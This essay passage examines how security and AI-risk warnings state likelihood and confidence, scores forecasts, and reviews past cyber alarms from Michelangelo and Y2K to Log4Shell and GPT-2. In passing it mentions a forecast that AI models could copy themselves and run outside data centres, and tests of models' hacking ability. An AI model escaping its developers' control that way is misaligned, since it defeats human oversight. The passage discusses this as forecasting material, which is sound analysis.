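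The September 11 attacks are the usual example of a warning that came too late. In August 2026 a House Intelligence Committee review quoted Ben Buchanan of Johns Hopkins University, who compared the challenge of AI to the "failure of imagination" that the 9/11 Commission found. Lawson (2026), in *The 9/11 Lesson for AI?*, replies that officials in the 1990s imagined too many threats. They worried about chemical, biological and cyber terrorism, could not decide which to concentrate on, and missed the hijackers. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks more alarms would have helped. But Jen Easterly, a former head of CISA, thinks the signs of danger are often visible but hard to assemble into a picture that makes people act. If an official had done that in August 2001, using intelligence that outsiders could not examine, the rule would have allowed a private call to the airlines but no warning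 to their passengers.

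## The case for stating how likely and how sure

An official who suspected a hijacking plot in August 2001 could have stayed silent or called the airlines privately, but could also have told passengers how likely a hijacking seemed and admitted that the evidence was thin. People who hold the third view of security warnings want this to be normal practice. They would publish early, but state likelihood and confidence separately and say what new evidence would change their minds.

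For the hospitals with the flawed remote-access program, such a warning might read: "There is a 30% chance that criminals will break into at least five British hospitals through this program before 1 July 2027. We have low confidence in that figure because it rests on one laboratory test and two failed attacks. We would raise the estimate to 60% if a working exploit went on sale, and lower it to 10% if nine in ten hospitals installed the patch." The warning leaves out whether the criminals will use AI, which outsiders would struggle to check, but they can check on 1 July 2027 whether the break-ins happened.

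### From "serious possibility" to official scales

In March 1951 the board that oversaw American intelligence estimates wrote that an attack on Yugoslavia was "a serious possibility". A State Department official asked Sherman Kent, a member of the board, what odds he meant. Kent said 65 to 35 in favour, which startled the official, who had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds. Kent then asked his colleagues, and their answers ran from 20% to 80%, although they had all approved the same sentence.

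In his 1964 essay *Words of Estimative Probability*, Kent proposed tying five phrases to numbers. "Almost certain" would mean 93%, give or take 6 points, and "probable" 75%, give or take 12. The other three phrases were "chances about even", "probably not" and "almost certainly not". He had started with eleven grades but dropped them because intelligence evidence was too poor for such fine distinctions. Some colleagues, whom he called the "poets", objected even to five, and one accused him of giving language "a bogus precision". In a later preface, the CIA noted that Kent's efforts to quantify judgments "did not prevail".

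Others kept returning to the idea of stating likelihood and confidence. Marchio's *If the Weatherman Can* describes how the director of the US Defense Intelligence Agency asked in the 1970s why his analysts could not give percentages as weather forecasters did. In 1976, according to the National Intelligence University, the agency tried percentages for likelihood and letters for confidence in the sources, then abandoned the scheme. The flawed October 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes contained statements of confidence that nobody had defined. Two years later Congress required reviewers to check whether intelligence reports expressed their uncertainties properly.

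ODNI's current directive gives analysts seven bands of likelihood. Analysts should also name indicators that would change a judgment and explain how a new judgment differs from earlier ones. The UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) sets out a similar "probability yardstick". The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews climate science for governments, adopted its own version in 2010, explained in *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010).

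| UK yardstick (approximate) | ODNI | IPCC |
|---|---|---|
| Remote chance: up to 5% | Almost no chance: 1–5% | Exceptionally unlikely: 0–1% |
| Highly unlikely: 10–20% | Very unlikely: 5–20% | Very unlikely: 0–10% |
| Unlikely: 25–35% | Unlikely: 20–45% | Unlikely: 0–33% |
| Realistic possibility: 40% to just under 50% | Roughly even chance: 45–55% | About as likely as not: 33–66% |
| Likely or probable: 55–75% | Likely: 55–80% | Likely: 66–100% |
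| Highly likely: 80–90% | Very likely: 80–95% | Very likely: 90–100% |
| Almost certain: 95% to just under 100% | Almost certain: 95–99% | Virtually certain: 99–100% |

The same word can mean different things on different scales. A British analyst who calls an attack "unlikely" means roughly a one-in-four to one-in-three chance, but a climate scientist may use the word for anything from 0 to 33%. The British scale also has no term for an exactly even chance.

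British analysts rate confidence on its own scale of high, moderate or low, after considering their information, how rigorously they have examined it, and how complex and fast-moving the subject is. They also state where the remaining doubt comes from and, where possible, what would reduce it. Climate authors use five levels, based on the evidence and how far experts agree. Mastrandrea and colleagues tell them not to treat confidence as a probability, and not to use "about as likely as not" to express ignorance, since "50%" and "we don't know" are different claims.

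These distinctions are hard to apply. Janzwood, in *Confident, likely, or both?*, notes criticism that climate authors applied the scheme inconsistently and that the differences between its scales remain unclear. The National Intelligence University made a similar complaint about American confidence levels, because the same factors determine both an analyst's confidence and the likelihood.

### What British and international assessors wrote about AI

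The NCSC's *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, published in May 2025, applies the British yardstick to AI. It rates fully automated, end-to-end advanced cyberattacks as "unlikely to 2027". On the yardstick, that means a chance of roughly 25% to 35%, which is higher than a hospital manager might assume from the word "unlikely". The report also gives a "realistic possibility" that critical systems will become more vulnerable to advanced attackers by 2027 if security measures do not keep pace.

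Readers learn much more from this than from "AI could hack hospitals", but the assessment has gaps. The NCSC gave no confidence ratings, so outsiders can't tell whether "unlikely" rests on secret intelligence or on informed guesswork. "To 2027" could mean the start or the end of that year. Five of the six key judgments include "almost certainly", and some of those are hard to imagine being false, such as the judgment that insufficient cyber security will almost certainly give capable attackers more opportunity to misuse AI.

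In January 2024 the NCSC predicted that AI would almost certainly increase the volume and impact of cyberattacks within two years, so that forecast is already due for checking. That requires deciding which attacks to count, how to measure impact, and how much of any increase AI caused.

Bengio and colleagues explain their doubts better. They judge AI "very likely" to have contributed to the growth of phishing and deepfake fraud, since the work is well within AI's abilities and several sources report attackers using it. They think AI's contribution to data theft was limited. In their section on evidence gaps, they explain that tests can overstate a model's hacking ability if it saw the test material in training. Tests can also understate that ability if the testers failed to draw it out fully or if the model got stuck where a human attacker would have stepped in. But "very likely" describes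 the cause of a past trend, which is difficult to attribute, so no future event will show whether the judgment was right.

### Scoring a record of warnings

The Brier score is a standard measure of how accurate probability forecasts are. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The best possible score is 0 and the worst is 1.

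Suppose a security company gives each of ten warnings an 80% chance, and three come true. Its score is

(3 × 0.2² + 7 × 0.8²) / 10 = (0.12 + 4.48) / 10 = 0.46.

If it had given each warning 30%, the score would have been

(3 × 0.7² + 7 × 0.3²) / 10 = (1.47 + 0.63) / 10 = 0.21.

If the company gives all ten the same probability f, its score is 0.21 + (f − 0.3)². The best choice is therefore 30%, and any higher or lower figure scores worse. More generally, forecasters get the best expected score by stating the probability they really believe, so scoring discourages both exaggeration and false reassurance.

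The company that says 30% every time is perfectly calibrated, but its warnings don't help a hospital decide which threat to prepare for first. A warner who gave 80% to the three attacks that came and 10% to the other seven would have a Brier score of 0.019. That record would be good evidence that the warner could tell real threats from imaginary ones.

A warning that says "could" can't be scored this way because it doesn't give a probability. Kent listed "could", "may" and "might" as synonyms for "possible", a word he reserved for important events whose odds an analyst could not estimate. He added that "could" sometimes means only that somebody is able to do something. If criminals do not attack the hospitals, a "could" that meant 1% scores 0.0001 and one that meant 99% scores 0.98, and the author can choose the meaning afterwards. "Unlikely" can be scored at least roughly. Taking it as 30%,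 the NCSC will score 0.09 if no fully automated advanced attack happens within the forecast period and 0.49 if one does.

OpenAI's statement that it could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra was close to what Kent meant by "possible". He thought the word was useful for alerting people to prepare, as long as writers did not dull their readers with "a lot of 'possibles' of little real consequence".

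### Rare attacks and prevented attacks

Catastrophes are too rare to give forecasters much of a track record. If a nationwide attack on hospitals has a true probability of 5% a year, there is a 36% chance that twenty years pass without one. In that case, a forecaster who said 1% every year would score better than one who correctly said 5%.

Forecasters can build a record faster by also predicting smaller events that would probably come before a catastrophe, such as a model breaking into a particular test network by June, or CISA adding a flaw in hospital software to its catalogue this year. Ten such forecasts a month produce 120 scores in a year. A good record on these makes a forecaster worth listening to about catastrophes, but it can't prove that the skill carries over.

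A warning that people heed can worsen the forecaster's score. Suppose an agency gives an 80% chance of attack, and 180 of 200 hospitals install the patch, so the criminals go elsewhere. The agency scores 0.64, where lower is better, while a rival that said 10% and persuaded nobody to act scores 0.01. If officials cared about their scores, they would have a reason to warn in ways that people ignore.

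The agency can avoid this by making its forecast conditional, giving 80% if fewer than half the hospitals install the patch by March and 10% otherwise. Scorers then count only the forecast whose condition came true. The NCSC did something similar when it attached its "realistic possibility" to the assumption that security measures would lag or stay the same. But if at least half the hospitals install the patch in time, the 80% forecast never gets a score, even though it persuaded hospitals to act.

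Some evidence about the threat may still exist. Investigators can check whether the 20 hospitals that ignored the warning were attacked, though those hospitals may also be less secure in other ways. Investigators can also set up decoy computers running the old version of the program and see whether anyone attacks them. If nobody attacks the decoys for a year, the agency probably overestimated the threat.

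### Numbers with little behind them

The poets' complaint about bogus precision is strongest for forecasts about AI. The UK government gives its analysts words to use instead of percentages because most intelligence judgments do not rest on quantitative data, and an exact figure would suggest that they do. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) drew on a workshop of 22 experts and found no consensus on the best way to model AI risk. Engineers' methods for nuclear plants assume that they can identify most of the ways a plant might fail. Nobody can do that for a general-purpose AI model, and it is also hard to get well-calibrated estimates from experts.

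*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* shows how uncertain estimates of these risks can be. For one of its nine risk models, nine human experts gave two rounds of estimates with a discussion in between. They disagreed far more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities, and the spread grew as the AI abilities in question became more advanced. Language models standing in for experts often predicted less uplift from AI than the humans did, and were more certain. The paper advises against using its exact numbers for decisions.

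High confidence is even harder to reach when an argument has many steps. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) studied part of an argument that a model would not help hackers, with seven components that all had to hold. To be 95% confident in the whole, a developer needs 99.3% confidence in every component, since 0.993⁷ is about 0.95. With 90% confidence in each, confidence in the whole falls to 48%. Barrett and colleagues doubt that developers can reach 99.3% on claims about the future. Unlike the climate panel, they express confidence as a probability, which they compare to the record of a weather forecaster who is right about sunny days 19 times out of 20. AI forecasters have no such record yet, so the probability is hard to justify.

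The climate panel restricts numbers when evidence is weak. Mastrandrea and colleagues allow a likelihood for a single event only when confidence is high or very high. When evidence is limited and experts disagree, authors should say so and give neither a likelihood nor a confidence level. Under this rule, the hospital warning above would not include the 30% figure.

That seems too strict for a warning. The hospital's board must still decide whether to spend money, so it will treat the probability as above or below its threshold even if nobody states a figure. Without the analyst's estimate, the board has to guess with less information. The British government also needs to compare risks. According to the Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology*, officials combine attackers' intent, their capability and their targets' vulnerability into one percentage, so that they can plot a cyberattack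 on the same chart as non-malicious risks.

A rough number is also easier to correct than a vague word. The nine models were built partly to let experts pinpoint where they disagree, and Barrett and colleagues found that estimating confidence can improve a safety argument even when the final figure is doubtful. A wide range with a low confidence rating avoids the false precision of a figure like "37%", which the poets are right to reject.

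### Authors who hedge everything

A timid author can use the scales to avoid committing to a judgment. An agency could label every AI threat "a realistic possibility, with low confidence" and never have to admit a mistake. Kent thought that analysts facing a hard judgment look for a phrase that seems to mean something but absolves them of responsibility. The National Intelligence University noticed an apparent habit of choosing "moderate" confidence for most reports.

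Scoring discourages some of this hedging. Someone who says 50% every time gets a Brier score of 0.25 whatever happens, which is worse than the company that said 30% and far worse than the warner who could tell the threats apart. Confidence ratings don't affect the Brier score, but outsiders can compare the scores of high-confidence and low-confidence forecasts. If the scores don't differ over a large number of each, the ratings are probably just a way to avoid blame. ODNI also tells analysts not to avoid difficult judgments merely to reduce the risk of being wrong.

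None of this catches an author who makes only safe forecasts, since a near-truism marked "almost certain" scores very well. The remedy is for someone else to choose the questions. Hospitals or a regulator could put the same ten questions to the agencies, the AI companies and the sceptics each year and publish all the answers. Matt Tait's "zero chance" that Anthropic's most capable models could copy themselves and run outside data centres would then count as a forecast of 0%, and one such copy would give it a score of 1, the worst possible.

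## Whether earlier cyber alarms came true

No regulator asks people who issue security warnings the same questions each year, so past cyber alarms can only be judged case by case. People who favour early warnings and their critics both cite these cases. Most of the alarms included several claims, and often the one about a flaw was right but the one about the damage was wrong.

### The Michelangelo virus

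Michelangelo was a virus that spread on floppy disks. If someone started an infected computer on 6 March, the artist's birthday, the virus overwrote part of the hard disk with random data. According to Rosenberger's *Michelangelo fiasco* (1992), a day-by-day record of the scare, one computer maker had shipped up to 500 infected machines, and Intel found the virus in 839 packages of one of its programs.

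People disagreed about how many computers had the Michelangelo virus. John McAfee, who sold antivirus software, was the main source for a figure of five million worldwide. In Smith's *The Little Virus That Didn't*, McAfee says he told reporters "50,000 to 5 million, take your pick". A colleague quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *McAfee & Michelangelo* remembers the range as 5,000 to five million, along with a caution that nobody had the data. News agencies reported only the top figure.

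The estimate was weak even before the day came. McAfee told Smith that it rested on a study that had found the virus on 15% of computers at 600 sites. But in January 1992 he had told a news agency that Michelangelo made up 14% of infection *reports*, about 6,000 in a year, and a virus's share of known infections is poor evidence of how many computers have it. The trade journal Virus Bulletin made a similar error. After inspectors at a Cuban computer fair found Michelangelo in 27 of 75 infections, its correspondent predicted "a day of reckoning worldwide".

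Charles Rutstein, a researcher at a computer security association, told reporters beforehand to expect no more than 10,000 infected computers, and he was about right. Reporters who went looking after 6 March found a few thousand. AT&T lost data on two of its 250,000 PCs; a 15% infection rate would have meant 37,500 infected machines. McAfee later estimated that 10,000 computers had been hit and said that precautions partly explained the low number.

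Precautions can't explain a gap that wide. Symantec, another antivirus company, said that more than 250,000 people had obtained its free removal program, and some shops sold out of antivirus software. If millions of computers had carried Michelangelo, all this scanning would have found it widely. Instead, people found a mostly harmless virus called Stoned about three times as often as Michelangelo. Rutstein thought the scare was overhyped, but he also wrote that the hype was justified if it had saved one critical machine at a hospital. This is the simplest argument for early warning, but it leaves out what everyone else spent on precautions.

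### The "cyber Pearl Harbor"

In 1991 Winn Schwartau, a security consultant, warned Congress of an "electronic Pearl Harbor", a surprise attack on the country through its computers. The phrase also appears in the U.S. Senate's *S. Hrg. 105-614*, the record of a June 1998 hearing. The record also describes earlier testimony by the hacker group L0pht that a small, skilled and well-funded team could shut down communications and utilities. The Infowarrior mailing list's *Stop saying 'cyber Pearl Harbor'* lists more examples from 2001, 2004 and 2006.

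The best-known warning is *Defending the Nation from Cyber Attack* (2012), a speech by the American defence secretary, Leon Panetta. He began with recorded attacks. Two months earlier, a virus called Shamoon had ruined more than 30,000 computers at Saudi Arabia's state oil company, and attackers had recently disrupted the websites of large American banks. He then said that intruders had gained access to the control systems of American infrastructure, a claim his audience could not check. Next he warned that attackers "could" derail trains carrying lethal chemicals, contaminate city water supplies or black out large parts of the country. Several such attacks at once, combined with a physical one, "could be a 'cyber Pearl Harbor'". He wanted Congress to pass a cybersecurity bill.

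Nothing like the attack Panetta described has happened to the United States in the fourteen years since. Hackers did cut power to more than 200,000 customers in Ukraine in December 2015, so he was right that such attacks were possible, but the outage lasted only several hours and was far from national paralysis. Sean Lawson and Michael Middleton's *Cyber Pearl Harbor*, which traces the phrase from 1991 to 2016, found that government officials were mainly responsible for spreading it and that news media repeated the claims uncritically. Many of the claims lacked evidence and were vague about who would attack. The warnings also gave no dates, so nobody can strictly call them false alarms.

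Exercises made the early alarms somewhat more credible. Lawson describes "The Day After... in Cyberspace II", a 1996 RAND exercise in which Iran launched cyberattacks on its neighbours and the United States. The United States is now at war with Iran, and Lawson judges cyberattacks the least effective of Iran's responses so far. The military ran its own exercise, Eligible Receiver, in 1997. The Heritage Foundation's *Are We Ready for a Cyber-Pearl Harbor?* reports that the attacking hackers claimed they could have brought down much of the power grid and the emergency telephone system, but the Pentagon published nothing that would let outsiders verify this.

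Exercises that rehearse a cyberattack are poor evidence that a crisis will come, because the organisers assume from the start that the attack succeeds. *An Electronic Pearl Harbor?*, in Issues in Science and Technology, made the same objection to the whole genre, whose scenarios had remained "only scenarios". According to Lawson, the AI companies that now rehearse for a catastrophe expect one within six to twelve months of October 2026, most likely a cyberattack.

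Many analysts expected Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 to bring a major cyberwar. They had a precedent in NotPetya, a destructive program that Russian military hackers released in Ukraine in 2017 and that spread to companies around the world. About an hour before the invasion, Russia disabled tens of thousands of satellite modems, some of them in other European countries, and its hackers wiped data at Ukrainian organisations. In April, Ukrainian defenders stopped an attempt to cut the power again. These attacks were serious but did not decide anything on the battlefield, and the expected wave of attacks on Western infrastructure did not arrive. Better defences explain part of this. Another reason is that Russia could destroy power stations more reliably with missiles than with cyberattacks.

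### Four warnings about worms

On 23 October 2008 Microsoft released a patch for a Windows flaw outside its monthly schedule and warned that attackers might use the flaw in a "wormable exploit", one that could spread from computer to computer without anybody clicking on anything. The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a history that the US government commissioned, recounts what followed. The Conficker worm appeared on 21 November, and within a day the number of infected machines probing one research network rose from about 3,000 an hour to 115,000. In January 2009 a security firm estimated that 30% of Windows computers still lacked the patch. Conficker infected British, French and German military computers, and a year after its release it was on between five and thirteen million machines.

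Conficker also prompted a much louder warning. Researchers who took apart a new version found that from 1 April 2009 it would look for instructions at web addresses drawn from a daily list of 50,000 new ones. A researcher at SRI International, a research institute, told the New York Times that in the worst case the worm could disrupt "not just countries, but the Internet itself". According to the Los Angeles Times' *April 1 damage from Conficker worm not likely to catch up* (2009), a public-relations firm offered an interview with an antivirus company's expert and added, "Nobody knows what Conficker will unleash."

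Some people predicted fairly well what the Conficker worm would do on 1 April 2009. The day before, Sachs (2009) wrote in *Feeling Conflicted about Conficker?* that the worm would change how it communicated and "we don't expect much of anything else to happen". Hypponen (2009) pointed out that infected machines could already pass instructions to one another, so the worm's operators had no need to wait for 1 April. On the day, Microsoft reported in *April 1, 2009 and Conficker* (2009) that infected machines had started to use a new list of addresses, and that it had seen no new attacks. A week later the worm began to install a spam program and fake antivirus software that frightened people into paying.

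Anyone able to read the Conficker worm's code could find the date, but the disaster was speculative. The Conficker Working Group, a coalition of companies and researchers that registered the internet addresses the worm would contact before its operators could, believes it prevented something worse. That may well be true, but the history that reports this is based on interviews with fifteen of the group's own members. Some of them also wondered whether the publicity had scared off the operators, in which case the alarm itself did some good.

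The other two cases follow Conficker's pattern up to a point. On 14 March 2017 Microsoft patched a flaw in the way Windows computers share files. A month later a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published a working exploit for the flaw, and on 12 May a worm called WannaCry used it to lock computers in about 150 countries. The worm disrupted around a third of the hospital trusts in England, although the health service's technology agency had told them in March and April to install the patch. They had 59 days to do so, compared with 29 days before Conficker for the hospitals that installed Microsoft's October 2008 patch late.

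In May 2019 Microsoft patched another Windows flaw, BlueKeep, and said that a worm could use it to spread as WannaCry had. It took the unusual step of also patching versions it no longer supported, and the US National Security Agency issued its own warning. Researchers built working exploits, but no worm appeared. When attackers began using the flaw widely that autumn, they only tried to install cryptocurrency miners, and they often crashed the machines instead.

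### False reports and a missed attack

In November 2011 an intelligence centre run by the state of Illinois reported that somebody in Russia had hacked a small water utility and burned out a pump. It based this on a login from a Russian IP address in the utility's records. Federal investigators found no sign of an attack. The login was by a contractor who was checking the system at the utility's request while on a family holiday in Russia.

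On 30 December 2016 the Washington Post reported that Russian hackers had penetrated the American electricity grid through a utility in Vermont. The government had just published a list of indicators of compromise from Russian operations, and the utility had found a match on one laptop, which was not connected to the grid. Such a match is a reason to investigate, but the newspaper treated it as a confirmed intrusion. Investigators later thought that an employee had only checked a Yahoo email account, since one of the listed addresses belonged to Yahoo.

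The toothbrush story had even less evidence behind it. Early in 2024 a Swiss newspaper reported that criminals had used three million internet-connected toothbrushes to overwhelm a company's website. The security firm Fortinet, whose employee had given the interview, said the example was hypothetical and the newspaper had stretched it. The newspaper replied that Fortinet had presented the attack as real. No victim came forward, and asking for the victim's name before publication would probably have stopped the story.

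All three reports were discredited within weeks, after somebody asked the people who ran the equipment or could have seen the attack. Such reports are easier to correct than forecasts.

The opposite error, a missing warning, is harder to notice. In 2020 Russian intelligence hid malicious code in updates to Orion, a network-management program made by the company SolarWinds. About 18,000 customers installed the tampered updates, and the intruders then broke into several American government departments. Experts had warned in general terms about attacks through software suppliers, but nobody publicly warned about Orion until December, when the security firm FireEye discovered the code while investigating a breach of its own network. By then the intruders had been inside some networks for most of the year. The attack endangered customers who installed updates promptly, as security guides advise.

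### The millennium bug

Many old programs stored the year as two digits, so a computer might read 2000 as 1900. Governments and consultants warned from the mid-1990s that this "Y2K" bug would cause failures around the world on 1 January 2000. The flaw was documented, and anyone could test for it by setting a computer's clock forward, but the scale of the consequences was a guess. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, cited expert estimates that 1% to 3% of the world's embedded chips would fail, out of as many as 25 billion. That would be up to 250 million to 750 million chips, but the estimate didn't cover how many of those failures would do any harm.

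The Y2K failures that did occur were small. Slate's *Were the Y2K Preparations in Vain?* mentions a New York man who was charged a $91,000 late fee on a video rental. The Irish Times' *An epic global disaster that failed to materialise* adds an American spy satellite that was out of action for a few days. Estimates of worldwide Y2K spending ranged from $200 billion to $500 billion, including about $100 billion by the United States.

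Supporters of the Y2K repairs said they had worked. The best available test is how countries that did much less repair fared. *The Y2K scare* (Quiggin 2005) concentrates on Italy, which critics at the time thought the least prepared of the rich countries. Italy's official Y2K committee first met in February 1999, and the country repaired only critical systems. A British task force advised travellers to avoid Italy and Germany for five weeks around the new year, and the American and Australian governments planned to withdraw non-essential embassy staff from some unprepared countries. Italy had no serious trouble. Neither did Russia, South Korea, China or Paraguay, which also appear on lists of countries that spent little.

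Defenders of the spending reply that these countries depended less on computers. This is plausible for Paraguay, but Quiggin calls it absurd for Italy and points out that countries with older machines should have had more failures, since the bug was worst in old code. The defenders also argue that Italy benefited from American repairs. For example, an Italian bank that bought its software from an American company would have received the corrected version whether or not Italy had a committee. Quiggin answers that this contradicts the official story, in which every organisation had to check vast numbers of its own devices, and asks why Australia did not copy Italy.

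There was also evidence before January 2000, because many organisations began their 2000 financial year in mid-1999. Quiggin's *An echo of Y2K* (Crooked Timber, 2009) notes that none had serious problems. The consultancy Gartner had estimated that 35% of all Y2K failures would happen during 1999, which implies about twice as many in 2000. Since nobody reported a critical system failure in 1999, Quiggin reasons that the best forecast for 2000 was also zero, even without further repairs. He would have repaired in advance only the few systems that could never stop, and fixed the rest when they failed.

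Quiggin had been a public sceptic in 1999, so he was defending his own record. But he had also risked his reputation on a dated forecast, which came true. His comparison is good evidence that most of the extra money bought little. It is much weaker evidence that repairing central systems was a waste, because Italy did some of that too. Nobody can compare the United States with a rich country that did nothing, and Quiggin himself complains that no government carried out a serious evaluation afterwards.

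Guenier (2000), in *Y2K aftermath*, blames the media for the stories about falling planes and describes the real risk as failures in ordinary business systems. He compares Y2K spending to fire insurance, which is worth buying even if the house never burns down. The comparison is fair, but insurance can still be overpriced. By the cost-loss rule, if there was a 10% chance of avoidable disaster, America's $100 billion made sense only if the disaster would have cost more than $1 trillion, about a tenth of the country's annual output at the time.

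Officials had little reason to make that calculation. Anyone who recommended waiting would have been blamed for a failure but would have gained little from any savings. Recommending that everything be repaired carried no such risk, because a quiet new year would look like success. In *Y2K*, Quiggin recalls that everyone claimed victory when the day passed without incident.

### Log4Shell

Log4j is a free component that thousands of programs use to record what happens on a system. Some versions had a flaw, called Log4Shell, that an attacker could exploit by typing specially written text into, say, a login box. When Log4j recorded the text, it treated part of it as an instruction, contacted a computer that the attacker controlled, and could then run whatever code it received.

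An engineer at the Chinese company Alibaba privately reported the Log4j flaw on 24 November 2021. It became public on 9 December, and the volunteers who maintain Log4j released a repaired version the next day. The flaw received the highest possible severity score, 10 out of 10. Jen Easterly, then the head of CISA, called it "one of the most serious I've seen in my entire career", and CISA gave civilian government departments two weeks to deal with it. The Washington Times (2022) reported that Dragos had pointed to electric power, water, food and transport as industries that might suffer.

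The US government's Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of officials and industry experts, investigated the Log4j software flaw. In its *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (2022), published seven months after the event, the board said it knew of no significant attack on critical infrastructure through Log4j. "Somewhat surprisingly", it found, attackers had also used the flaw less than many experts predicted.

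Security teams worked through weekends and the December holidays to repair their systems, which may be why the damage was limited. The evidence for this is stronger than for Y2K, because there is a record of what happened to unrepaired systems. Attackers began scanning for vulnerable machines within hours. A security firm investigated several ransomware attacks that used the flaw between January and March 2022, and state-backed hackers used it as well. A wave of attacks on unpatched servers running one popular product began on 19 January. Patched servers would have been safe from these attacks, so the patches must have prevented some harm.

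Nobody knows how often attackers used the flaw. The board found no authoritative source, many organisations do not collect the information, and reporting is mostly voluntary. Insurance Journal (2022) noted the board's caution that some cyberattacks go unreported. Verdict quoted a security company's executive who found it hard to believe that so widespread a flaw had done no real damage to infrastructure, but he named no victim. Some of the activity that caused early alarm may have come from security researchers. One company saw 400 attempts a second, but defenders struggled to distinguish attacks from security firms' scans, and another company attributed only about 57% of the first week's activity to known malicious actors.

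One government department spent 33,000 hours responding to the Log4j vulnerability, about a year's work for sixteen people. The Cyber Safety Review Board found that the effort delayed other important work, including the response to other vulnerabilities, and contributed to burnout. The board still thought the danger was real and expected vulnerable copies of Log4j to remain in use for perhaps a decade. It could not measure how much the patching achieved, because no one had collected the attack records needed to compare organisations that patched in the first week with similar ones that took until February.

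### GPT-2

The first well-known case involving an AI model was about text, not break-ins. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue a short prompt with a page of fairly convincing prose. The company published a small version and held back the full one because it feared that people would use the model to produce fake news, impersonate others and automate spam and phishing. Nobody had yet misused the model, so OpenAI based this fear on the quality of its writing.

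OpenAI then released larger versions in May and August and watched how people used them. In August two graduate students published their own copy of the full model. OpenAI released the original in November and said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

OpenAI's warning was a false alarm about GPT-2 but an early warning about models that write well. Bengio and colleagues now think AI has very likely contributed to the growth of phishing. OpenAI had not said what period its warning covered, so an assessment in November 2019 would have found it wrong, while one in 2026 would have found it right, with seven years' lead time.

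### What the good warnings had in common

| Alarm | Who warned | Evidence at the time | Remedy | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michelangelo, 1992 | Antivirus sellers, the press | Real virus, guessed number of infections | Removal programs | Thousands of computers hit, not millions |
| "Cyber Pearl Harbor", 1991 onwards | Officials, consultants | Smaller attacks, exercises | None specific | No such attack on the United States |
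| Y2K, 1990s | Governments, consultants | Real flaw, guessed consequences | Repair or replacement | Minor faults, even where countries spent little |
| Windows patch, October 2008 | Microsoft | Named flaw, exploit in use | Patch | Conficker, 29 days later |
| Conficker's 1 April 2009 date | Researchers, the press | Date in the worm's code | Patch, removal tool | Nothing that day, fraud a week later |
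| Illinois pump, 2011 | State intelligence centre | Login from Russia | None | No attack had happened |
| Vermont utility, 2016 | Washington Post, officials | One matching address | None | No attack on the grid |
| Windows patch, March 2017 | Microsoft | Named flaw | Patch | WannaCry, 59 days later |
| GPT-2, 2019 | OpenAI | Samples of its writing | Staged release | No strong evidence of misuse by November |
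| BlueKeep, 2019 | Microsoft, NSA | Named flaw | Patch | Minor attacks, no worm |
| SolarWinds, 2020 | Nobody in public | None | None | Months of undetected spying |
| Log4Shell, 2021 | CISA, security firms | Named flaw, exploit in use | Patch | Many attacks, no known disaster |
| Cyberwar with Ukraine invasion, 2022 | Analysts, governments | NotPetya, earlier blackouts | General precautions | Serious attacks, none decisive |
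| Toothbrushes, 2024 | Swiss newspaper | One interview | None | No attack had happened |

Four of the warnings named a flaw and came with a patch from the software's maker: BlueKeep, Log4Shell and the two Windows flaws that were patched before worms used them. Attackers used all four flaws. A hospital that installed the patches at once would have needed a few days' work each time and avoided two of the worst worms of the period. This record strongly supports publishing early about named flaws. It also satisfies the sceptics, since outsiders could check each flaw themselves.

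A forecast of damage can be wrong even when there is a named flaw, a working exploit and a remedy. BlueKeep had all three, and no worm came. The Michelangelo virus was real and had a free cure, but the estimate was wrong by a factor of about 500. Most of the alarms that fell short combined a real virus, flaw or attack with a guess about its scale. The most accurate forecasts came from people who had counted infections or read the code, such as Rutstein and Hypponen. Their task was easier than it looks, because disasters are rare and anyone who always predicts calm will usually be right. Anyone who did so in April 2017, the month before WannaCry, would have wrongly reassured England's hospitals. Rutstein and Hypponen deserve more credit than such a forecaster, since one gave a number and the other an explanation.

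### Why remembered scares are a poor sample

After the Conficker date had passed, security expert Bruce Schneier told CBS News, "You need something with a name and a date to make the news." Plenty of other worms were doing more damage at the time. People remember the scares that have a date, and these are also the easiest to mock because everybody can see that nothing happened on the day. Hypponen listed five before Conficker, from Michelangelo to Blackworm in 2006. One of them, the CIH virus, did damage hundreds of thousands of computers in April 1999, mostly in Asia, but people who doubt cyber warnings seldom mention it.

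People forget dull warnings whether they were right or wrong. In March 2020 Microsoft patched another flaw that a worm could have used, nicknamed SMBGhost. No major worm followed, and few people outside the industry have heard of the flaw. The record of worm warnings listed above, two successes out of three, would look worse if it included every warning of that kind, and better if it included every flaw that attackers used quietly after a routine bulletin.

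People can misjudge how often warnings come true if they rely on the ones they remember. Suppose agencies and companies issue 200 warnings in a year and attacks follow 80 of them, so 60% are false alarms. Newspapers pick out ten that have a name and a date, and an attack follows only one of these. Readers will conclude that 90% of warnings are false. Someone who studied only famous disasters would instead overestimate how often warnings come true, because people had predicted something like almost every one of those disasters.

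A fair count would need a rule for choosing the warnings, such as including every alert that five named organisations issue in a year. Before the outcome was known, someone other than the warners would record the event each alert warned of and the date by which it should happen. Finding the misses would require a separate list of harmful attacks, because attacks that nobody warned about, such as the one on SolarWinds, don't appear in a list of warnings. The count would also need to track what happened to organisations that ignored each warning.

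CISA's catalogue of exploited flaws could supply some of the data on whether past warnings came true. But it can't be used to check warnings that aren't about a specific flaw, which include most forecasts of what AI will do to hospitals.

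## Reports of AI-run attacks: what was claimed and what was shown

Claims that criminals already use AI should be easier to check than forecasts, because there are records of the attacks. But those records seldom show what was running on the attacker's computer, and several well-known claims went beyond their evidence.

### "80% of ransomware attacks"

In April 2025, two researchers at MIT's Sloan School of Management and two employees of the security company Safe Security published *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race* (Siegel, Zeijlemaker et al., 2025), a working paper on ransomware attacks, in which criminals scramble a victim's files and demand money. They wrote that AI "drives 80% of the ransomware attacks". The exact figure was 80.83%, or 2,272 of 2,811 recorded incidents.

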